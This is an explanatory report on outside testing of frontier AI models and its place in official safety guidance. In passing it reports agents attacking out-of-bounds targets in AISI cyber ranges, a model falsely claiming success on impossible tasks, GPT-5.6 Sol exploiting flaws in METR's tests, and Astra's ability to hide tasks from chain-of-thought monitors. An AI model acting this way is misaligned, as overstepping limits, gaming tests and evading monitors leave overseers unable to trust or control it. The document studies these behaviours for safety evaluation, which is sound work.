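# Third-Party Tests of AI Capability and Autonomy: Their Validity and Their Place in Official Safety Guidance

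## Capability tests, autonomy tests and who runs them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In autumn 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's latest Claude models. Nearly all are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They can answer questions, reason through problems and write software. When connected to a command line or a web browser, they can also act by issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing another. A model that works this way is called an agent.

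The skills that make agents useful can also do harm. For example, someone fixing a flaw in a program needs much the same help as someone exploiting it. Developers therefore test their models before and after release, and a small number of outside bodies test them too. These tests are known as evaluations, or evals. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explained in 2026. If a model turns out to be good at hacking or biology, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests. If it misbehaves, the developer may postpone the release.

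### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do when it tries. One example is TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built to measure hands-on laboratory knowledge. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures from their own lab work, altering them so that nobody could look them up. They made three questions from each procedure by introducing an error and describing the failed experiment that resulted. The model has to find the error. Twelve other PhD scientists took the same test, and OpenAI set the threshold for concern at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. The difference shows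 that testers can mistake a refusal for inability.

An autonomy evaluation tests how long or complex a task a model can complete without human help. Testers often express autonomy as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the search. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts then discovered that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

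Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In one such test, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gives models an impossible programming task and checks whether they admit that they have not completed it. Admitting this takes hardly any skill, so the test mainly measures propensity. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to the GPT-5.5 system card, which OpenAI published in April 2026.

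People most easily confuse capability, autonomy and propensity when testing hacking. If a model breaks into a server when a tester tells it to, that is evidence of capability. If it gets the same instruction and works alone for two days before breaking in, that is also evidence of autonomy, because a model may know every technique and still fail a long task by losing track of its plan or persisting with an approach that doesn't work. If the tester gave it some other job and it broke into the server unasked, that is a finding about propensity, which a score for hacking skill would not have predicted.

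Whether an agent's action counts as unasked depends partly on how clearly the tester set the limits. During tests in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, told agents to attack simulated computer networks and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. The agents were allowed to hack only inside the simulation. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, its model's instructions named several systems as off limits but did not spell out how the agents could use the open internet. AISI considers that omission a possible contributing cause.

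### One test from start to finish

AISI based its test "The Last Ones", like its other tests, on an imagined danger. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this step risk modelling, in which staff trace a path from something a model can do to a real-world harm, then design a test around that path. In this test, an intruder already has a foothold in a company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to an AI agent. Short hacking puzzles, in which a model must find a hidden "flag" on a target system, do not capture this danger well. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that these puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

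The task therefore simulates a whole corporate network, in which the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps in nine stages, including scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and taking a program apart to see how it works. The network has ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software and reused passwords. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

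*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up of the range, in which the agent works in a simple loop of reasoning and acting and has access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking software. The agent may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the surrounding software condenses the record of earlier work when it gets too long. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied a version representative of the one it would launch and another that refused fewer requests. All of this is part of elicitation, the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

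Because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, AISI normally gives each leading model ten attempts and records how many steps it completes and how often it reaches the end. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. GPT-5.5 finished once in ten attempts according to its system card, though AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the early gap of three successes to one could easily be luck.

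In the last step, the developer, rather than the tester, compares the result with a threshold. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links what their models can do to the protections they will apply. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats capability thresholds as the core of these frameworks. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the risk becomes intolerable without sufficient protections. OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal.

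OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High but not Critical. The Last Ones could not have settled that question, because its network has no active defenders and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone has got inside. OpenAI based its decision on its own tests, mainly a days-long search for flaws in well-defended, widely used software, which yielded promising leads but no complete working attack. OpenAI also has 15 simulated networks, and counts one as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. Under a similar rule, GPT-5.5 would also have passed The Last Ones, where it succeeded once. Five months later, Astra became the first model OpenAI classed as Critical.

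Few models need a test as elaborate as AISI's, which simulates a large part of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes simpler tests that can come first. A developer can show that a new model scores below an older one already judged safe. If it can't, it can check for a particular skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to a catastrophe, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon. A simulation like AISI's makes most sense when neither check gives a reassuring result.

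### Who runs the tests

A developer that tests its own model is doing first-party testing. A customer that tries out a model before buying it, such as a bank, is doing second-party testing. A third-party evaluator, also called an outside evaluator, is neither developer nor customer. OpenAI's 15 simulated networks are first-party tests, while The Last Ones is a third-party test, even though OpenAI supplied the model and published the result in its system card.

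In its first year, AISI said that outside testers can check a company's claims without sharing its interest in the result, may find weaknesses its own staff missed, and keep governments informed. It also thought the science was not yet mature enough for outside tests to certify that a system is safe.

Beth Barnes founded ARC Evals, the best-known outside evaluator, in 2022 within the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. She had left OpenAI that summer, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. According to TIME, the first danger her group studied was self-replication, in which a model would earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. The models did badly even though the researchers gave them every advantage they could, including better prompts, suitable tools and extra training.

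Governments took up the idea in 2023. The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including a commitment to test new models for self-replication. In October an executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write guidelines for AI testing. In November, at a summit in Britain, the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that developers of the most powerful systems are responsible for making sure those systems are safe, including by testing them. AISI dates its work from the same month, and in December ARC Evals became an independent organisation under the name METR. The science lagged behind this enthusiasm, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME soon afterwards that "the evals are not ready."

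Six bodies come up most often:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how far agents can act alone and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It has also published METR's own task suite, software and draft protocol for other testers to use.
- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which includes strategic deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance in tests.
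- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.
- Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
- AISI is the British government's evaluator. It tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, for autonomous action, and for the strength of developers' safeguards. It changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025.
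- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the American counterpart. The Trump administration gave it that name in June 2025, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a new emphasis on the potential of commercial AI alongside the testing. By May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

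Most third-party testers work outside the developer's company and have access to its model for a limited time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded assessment, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its employees.

### Laws, codes and voluntary guidance

Public bodies can call for tests through laws, codes of practice or voluntary guidance, which differ in force. A law binds everyone within its scope, and breaking it can bring a penalty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of particularly powerful models to test them for safety, though NPR notes that it only recommends outside evaluators. A code of practice usually accompanies a law and describes in more detail a way to meet its duties. A company may be free not to sign the code, but the law's duties still apply. Voluntary guidance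 creates no legal duty. CAISI's remit is to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. "Official guidance" can refer to all of these, from binding rules to recommendations, so long as a public body issued or endorsed them.

Anyone who writes a test into such guidance has to consider its validity, which is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Success on The Last Ones is good evidence about poorly defended networks but weak evidence about well-defended ones. Coverage is the share of relevant dangers, models, settings and moments that a set of tests reaches, and it can have gaps even within a single field. AISI found that a model's performance may vary greatly between branches of hacking, so a low score in one gives little assurance about the others.

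## The case for putting outside tests into official guidance

Most large American AI developers agree that a model with certain abilities needs stronger protections. They measure those abilities in different ways and set different thresholds, according to METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government. One remedy would be for a public body to choose tests that outside evaluators have already built and write them into its guidance, so that every developer runs the same ones. The argument for doing this has five premises:

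1. Developers' own tests are not a sufficient basis for trust.
2. Established outside tests are valid.
3. They cover the dangers that matter.
4. Outside evaluators can be independent and well enough informed.
5. Guidance can refer to a test without freezing or spoiling it.

Therefore, official guidance should adopt established outside tests.

### What each premise claims

Premise 1 can hold even if developers are honest, because a developer can test carefully and still leave outsiders unable to check the result. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, told NIST that only three of 14 major developers ran tests for deliberate misuse that outsiders could reproduce. Stanford HAI would not consider even full reproducibility enough, because someone who repeats a developer's test examines only what the developer chose to examine. An outsider who designs a test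 can decide what to look for.

In premise 2, an established test means one with a published method and a record of results on several models, such as The Last Ones or METR's time horizon. A score on such a test has to support the conclusion people draw from it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, describes two ways this can go wrong. All five wrote in their own names but belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Their example was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. A model might score well only because it has memorised the answers, which makes the score a poor measure of its ability. Or the model might have the ability, but its users might fail to draw it out or benefit from it, so the score is a poor measure of the danger.

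Premise 3 is about the whole set of tests, because a valid test of hacking does not measure help with biological weapons. In its 2025 submission, METR listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as direct threats. It added three abilities that would make other dangers worse: working alone for long periods, automating AI research, and escaping human control. The premise holds only if established tests exist for each item on a list like this and evaluators run them early enough to matter.

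Premise 4 is that evaluators can get the information they need from a developer without losing their independence. These two requirements can conflict. Evaluators need a lot from the developer to do their job well. To repeat a developer's test, for instance, they may need a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to provide, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges. But an evaluator who relies on a company for access has a reason not to offend it.

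Premise 5 concerns what happens to a test once it appears in an official document. Guidance freezes a test if it keeps recommending the test after models have outgrown it. It spoils a test if publication lets the questions get into training data, so that later models have already seen them. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) warned NIST about spoiling and suggested a compromise in which developers publish some of a test's prompts and keep the rest hidden.

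The conclusion depends on all five premises. If developers' own tests were enough, guidance would not need outside ones. If outside tests were invalid or missed the main dangers, official approval would spread false confidence. Each premise can also hold for one test and fail for another, so the argument might justify adopting a hacking test while leaving out a deception test.

### What supporters expect to gain

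The most obvious benefit of putting outside tests into official guidance is that results would be easier to compare. If one developer tests hacking on simulated company networks and another uses short puzzles, nobody can tell from the scores which model is better at hacking. METR argued in 2025 that developers need outside help to create common standards and make sure everyone follows them. It asked the government to have NIST lead the writing of formal standards for how and when to measure critical abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, agrees that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

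Small details of a test's set-up can change its scores, so guidance that only named the test would not make scores comparable. The Stanford researchers cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompt shifted a language model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Guidance would therefore have to specify the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts, or at least require developers to report them.

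Shared tests would also make it harder for developers to choose favourable ones. A developer that selects its own tests could run ten and publish only the eight on which its model looks safe. If guidance named the tests in advance, readers would notice a missing result.

Supporters also expect less duplicated work. Each developer may build its own version of much the same test, and a company that sells in several countries may have to satisfy several governments. Apollo Research, answering an earlier NIST request, asked the agency to align American and international standards on how to evaluate powerful models and who designs the evaluations, arguing that international agreement would be better for business. Schuett and colleagues thought that matching NIST's guidance to existing international commitments could reduce compliance costs.

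Smaller developers could gain the most, since they may lack the staff to design tests for risks such as dangerous autonomy. They could start from the kit in METR's *Resources*. METR labelled the kit version 0.1 and warned users to expect many bugs, but offered it because so few ready-to-run proposals existed.

### The 2024 submissions to NIST

In July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor within NIST, invited comments on a draft of voluntary guidance for developers. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), covers large general-purpose models that people could misuse to cause serious harm. Evaluators, academics and industry groups replied and said what they wanted official guidance to contain.

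They were mostly concerned with how developers should test, and much less with which tests they should use. METR, whose time horizon would be an obvious candidate for adoption, suggested fuller guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards, according to its *Updates*. The draft told developers to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, which the Stanford researchers considered too vague to act on. They asked NIST to list the required items, including the prompts, the settings and any model used to mark the answers. They also wanted developers to release code and test data where possible, and to report any overlap between the test questions and the model's training data.

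Stanford HAI asked NIST to protect outside testers rather than prescribe tests. Researchers who probe a model may break its terms of service, and computer security researchers have faced legal threats for good-faith work. NIST's draft already recommended a "safe harbor" for outside safety research. Stanford HAI wanted NIST to specify the protections, such as a way to appeal when a developer accuses a researcher of breaking its terms.

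Schuett and colleagues came closer to giving test results an official role. They recommended that developers set capability thresholds. Developers could define these by benchmark scores or by "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They could then deploy a model only if it lacked the dangerous ability or had adequate protections. The researchers preferred this to estimating the probability of harm and comparing it with a limit, because such estimates are still unreliable. But they did not specify which benchmark to use, and mentioned WMDP to show why developers must validate their tests.

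They also wanted developers of larger models to do more. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of smaller models could follow a lighter version of the guidance.

A list of named tests did reach the US government a month later, but it went to a different agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, like NIST a part of the Commerce Department, had proposed a rule under which developers of powerful models would report their test results. In METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), the evaluator listed results that the Bureau could consider requesting:

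- For biology, it suggested scores on WMDP's biology questions and on LAB-Bench, a test of research skills, as well as uplift studies.
- For hacking, it suggested Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, and eyeballvul, which measures how well a model detects flaws in software.
- For AI research, it suggested MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering challenges. Developers would also report the time allowed, the number of attempts and the software around the model.
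- For autonomy, it suggested the time horizon on METR's own tasks and SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming.

METR had no benchmark to suggest for models that evade human control through deception. It proposed instead that developers report how robust their methods for detecting deceptive models are.

METR suggested that the rule itself refer to NIST's general guidance and that the Bureau put the named tests in its questions to companies. It expected new tests to supplement or replace those on its list. An agency can usually change a questionnaire more easily than a rule, so this arrangement is one way to satisfy premise 5.

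The U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the draft's fuller guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain, which Schuett and colleagues had also wanted.

By 2026, the discussion had moved on to agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised responses to a NIST request about securing them. In those responses, Google called for benchmarks designed for agents, and Princeton researchers called for ways to test reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs systems that work at least 99.9% of the time. In a response to another NIST document, AI 800-2, scholars at Princeton drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Their preliminary findings were consistent with a growing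 number of reports that agents' benchmark scores do not match their performance in real use. This bears on premise 2, because even a well-established test can be misleading about how an agent performs in real use.

### Three rival views

The Frontier Model Forum would leave developers in charge of testing. It says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. It argues that internal teams know their systems well, while few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure work on frontier models. The Forum therefore thinks developers should choose the timing and depth of outside assessments most likely to produce useful results.

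If a model is far from any dangerous threshold, outsiders might only confirm the developer's work by rerunning selected tests, checking that the tests measure what they are supposed to, or examining the reasoning that led from the results to a decision. If the model is near or beyond a threshold, the Forum sees value in outsiders applying methods of their own choice, and they can also supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum thus gives outside evaluators a real role but lets the developer decide when that role is appropriate. This in effect denies premise 1, since developers' own tests would remain the foundation and outside tests would be optional.

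The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body of nearly 400 companies, shares the Forum's caution about fixed requirements, though its submission did not discuss who should choose the tests. SIIA told NIST that the science of measuring misuse was in its infancy, and it wanted the guidance to recommend only what was technically feasible and to label everything else "aspirational". It also worried that lawmakers could turn a voluntary recommendation into a legal duty even if companies had no reliable way of carrying it out, since Colorado had already incorporated NIST guidance into its AI law. SIIA's position therefore conflicts with premise 2, because it considers the measurements immature, and with premise 5, because NIST cannot control how rigidly others apply its advice.

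The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raises the more basic objection that tests cannot show that a model is safe. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that a model's success at a task proves it has the ability, but argue that failure proves little because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do.

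Barnett and Thiergart consider misuse an easier problem than a model acting on its own. To guard against misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and they might manage this if they have versions of the model that attackers lack. They would lose that advantage if someone stole the model. To guard against a model acting on its own, testers must also work out what it tends to do in new situations, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for this, even in theory. Tests also can't reliably give early warning, because a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder one expected to precede it.

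MIRI therefore rejects premise 2 whenever someone concludes from a score that a model is safe. It also rejects premise 3, since testers cannot look for a danger that nobody has imagined. Yet MIRI (2024) wanted to give tests more power over developers in one respect, by asking NIST to have companies declare "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model crosses a capability threshold on specific tests. Ideally, qualified third parties would set or approve the thresholds. A developer would have to act on a bad result but could not treat a good one as permission to proceed. For the most severe risks, MIRI wanted a safety case that independent experts had assessed. Its submission is compatible with official tests as long as nobody treats passing them as proof of safety.

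The third rival view is that outsiders should examine the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this case and proposes several levels of assurance. On this view, premise 3 is false if "tests" means only tests of models, because some dangers depend on how a company trains, guards and uses its models. METR itself argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or while staff use the model internally.

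METR has since begun to examine companies directly. In March 2026, one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A test of how well Claude can hack or plan would not have revealed them, because they were in Anthropic's defences.

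## How developers' own testing compares with outside testing

One reason to doubt developers' own tests is that a company might test its models gently or hide bad results. Published results are unlikely to show whether others were hidden, but those from 2026 don't suggest gentle testing. OpenAI's staff drew stronger hacking performance from GPT-6 Astra than the outside firm that tested it, and OpenAI published its staff's findings. Tests of behaviour and safeguards give a stronger reason for doubt, because outsiders found problems that developers had missed, and sometimes the developer's own tests had produced more reassuring results.

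### What developers run and what they leave to others

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's dangerous capabilities covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (research that helps build better AI). It does not assess autonomy separately, although many of the tests require the model to work for hours without help.

For biology, OpenAI ran four tests for its High level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. All four are about troubleshooting laboratory work. Astra passed the threshold on three of them once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI may retire two of the four because models now score so high. OpenAI ran four more tests for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert create a new threat. In these, Astra has to predict things like how a change to a protein affects its function. Three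 use unpublished experimental data, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers. It scored below the threshold on all four, but OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary.

OpenAI tested hacking with four public benchmarks, two internal ones and long attacks on real software, including the browser attack described earlier. One internal benchmark has 22 targets modelled on software OpenAI uses in its own systems. Astra broke into ten of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

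The tests of self-improvement depend most on material from inside the company. One consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's threshold for High. In another, the model has to write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. No outsider could have built either test without OpenAI's help, and the self-improvement part of Astra's system card includes no outside results.

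Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three areas that the company tests under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model acts against people's intentions when a great deal depends on what it does. Anthropic reports hacking tests under a separate heading. It also tracks how much of its own AI research Claude leads, using what it calls an R&D Automation Index.

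Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits.

Outsiders usually test a model through an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. SecureBio tested Astra's biology capabilities, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking capabilities. AISI and Apollo Research looked mainly at its behaviour. METR concentrates on AI research and autonomy, but it doesn't test every leading model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but doesn't include Astra or any Google model.

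| Model and subject | Developer's own tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: biology | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, four of biological prediction, and tests of refusals | SecureBio: knowledge, tasks for agents, protein design and refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra: hacking | Four public benchmarks, two internal ones, and long attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular: 226 challenges on real software and hardware, ten long attacks and 22 short challenges |
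| GPT-6 Astra: AI research | Five tests, including 41 real research bugs | None in the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra: behaviour and monitoring | A simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, a test of staying within scope, and several tests of evading monitors | AISI: staying within scope, and four tests of how readable and controllable the model's reasoning is. Apollo Research: falsifying data |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: AI research and autonomy | The same suite of five AI research tests | METR: time horizon, without a reliable result |
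| Claude Opus 5: hacking | Anthropic's hacking tests | AISI: hacking |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: AI research | Anthropic's assessment of how much the models speed up its research | METR: testing of AI research ability |

Developers' own tests and outside tests overlap. SecureBio wrote the questions in one of OpenAI's four troubleshooting tests, and the company Dyno Therapeutics developed one of the tests for the Critical level. OpenAI also found that the scoring program in SEC-bench Pro, an outside hacking benchmark, could not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI improved the scoring and told the benchmark's maintainer.

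### What safety frameworks promise

Developers' safety frameworks commit them to very little outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wording of three developers' policies. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes "external evaluations" in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Under any of these policies, the developer decides when an outside test is appropriate or feasible, so it could skip one without clearly breaking its commitment.

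Vague wording is common in these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so others can check their judgements.

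Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to testing, the median was 17%, and matching the best on every criterion would still give only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, the usual way for a large company to have staff check work they did not do.

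These scores describe written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company's practice may differ. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a careful developer with a short framework would do badly. The ratings predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote. The scores still bear on premise 1, because a company's framework gives little indication of whether it will test thoroughly next time.

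If developers published more, it would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as auditors do in finance. They say most outside assessments now rely on public information and publicly available products.

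### Where outsiders agreed with the developer

OpenAI and SecureBio ran nearly the same test on Astra. Both used SecureBio's set of virology questions, on which human experts averaged 22%. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio excluded refusals and got 57.8%. Excluding them from OpenAI's run gives about 60%. The remaining two-point gap is small, given that SecureBio tested a pre-release version. All of Astra's scores are far above OpenAI's 31% threshold, so the choice of method did not affect the decision.

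Repeating a developer's test exactly is difficult but can be worthwhile. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat a test often find small but important problems, such as programming errors or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

More often, an outsider uses a different test and reaches a similar conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that the effect of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the speed of its AI research was in line with current trends, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. According to the AI commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, AISI found Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 at hacking but modestly worse. This fits Anthropic's view that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier.

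An outside tester may rely on the developer's evidence, which makes their agreement less independent than it looks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model and a version with fewer restrictions, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model exploited flaws in the test instead of solving some tasks. It cheated this way more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR still agreed with OpenAI that Sol had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided.

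### Where developers found more

Developers can use more computing power than outsiders, see more of the model and start earlier. All three advantages helped OpenAI with Astra.

In OpenAI's longest hacking tests, Astra worked at its highest reasoning setting and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It completed the browser attack and took under 12 hours to gain control of a hardened operating system, meaning one with strong built-in defences. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. Irregular saw the same steep rise in ability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, and some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model failed all seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

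OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", so their results don't necessarily conflict. But OpenAI's Critical level concerns well-defended targets, so someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below it. OpenAI's own test produced the more alarming result, and the company responded by strengthening its protections and restricting access.

The search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse, had a similar result. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would get past Astra's protections without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI then worked to block them. It doesn't say whether these would have met the criteria it set for the outside companies.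 OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, while the outside companies could see only which layer of protection had blocked an attempt. One part of OpenAI's automated search used the equivalent of running one specialised AI chip for about 200,000 hours.

A developer can also test a model during training and before staff start using it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. Outside evaluators typically receive a model only shortly before release.

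Lack of time also limited AISI's work on whether people can monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tested directly whether Astra could hide a forbidden task from a monitor and found that it sometimes could. AISI did not finish its tests of Astra as an agent, but it completed four simpler tests and found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade a monitor. For example, Astra followed instructions restricting what it wrote in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors.

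OpenAI's public interface shows users a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. AISI's smaller study found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, which would make it hard for anyone outside OpenAI to monitor the model. AISI noticed because it was using the same interface as customers.

### Where outsiders found something new

The clearest disagreement over Astra is about whether it stays within the limits of its task. In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and places a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol went after the target in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none, according to the technology company noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In OpenAI's separate simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour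 as Sol.

AISI found the opposite when it compared Astra with Sol. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-bounds targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra sometimes went out of bounds even when AISI had made the limits explicit, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

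AISI counted completed attacks, so some of the increase may reflect skill. If Sol and Astra tried equally often, the more skilled model would still succeed more often. Astra would then be more dangerous in this setting but no more inclined to break rules. Or Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of trespass OpenAI had already seen without learning to respect limits in general. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its test related to training and to the incident, and to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI's result is a strong reason to take that warning seriously, since OpenAI's test alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

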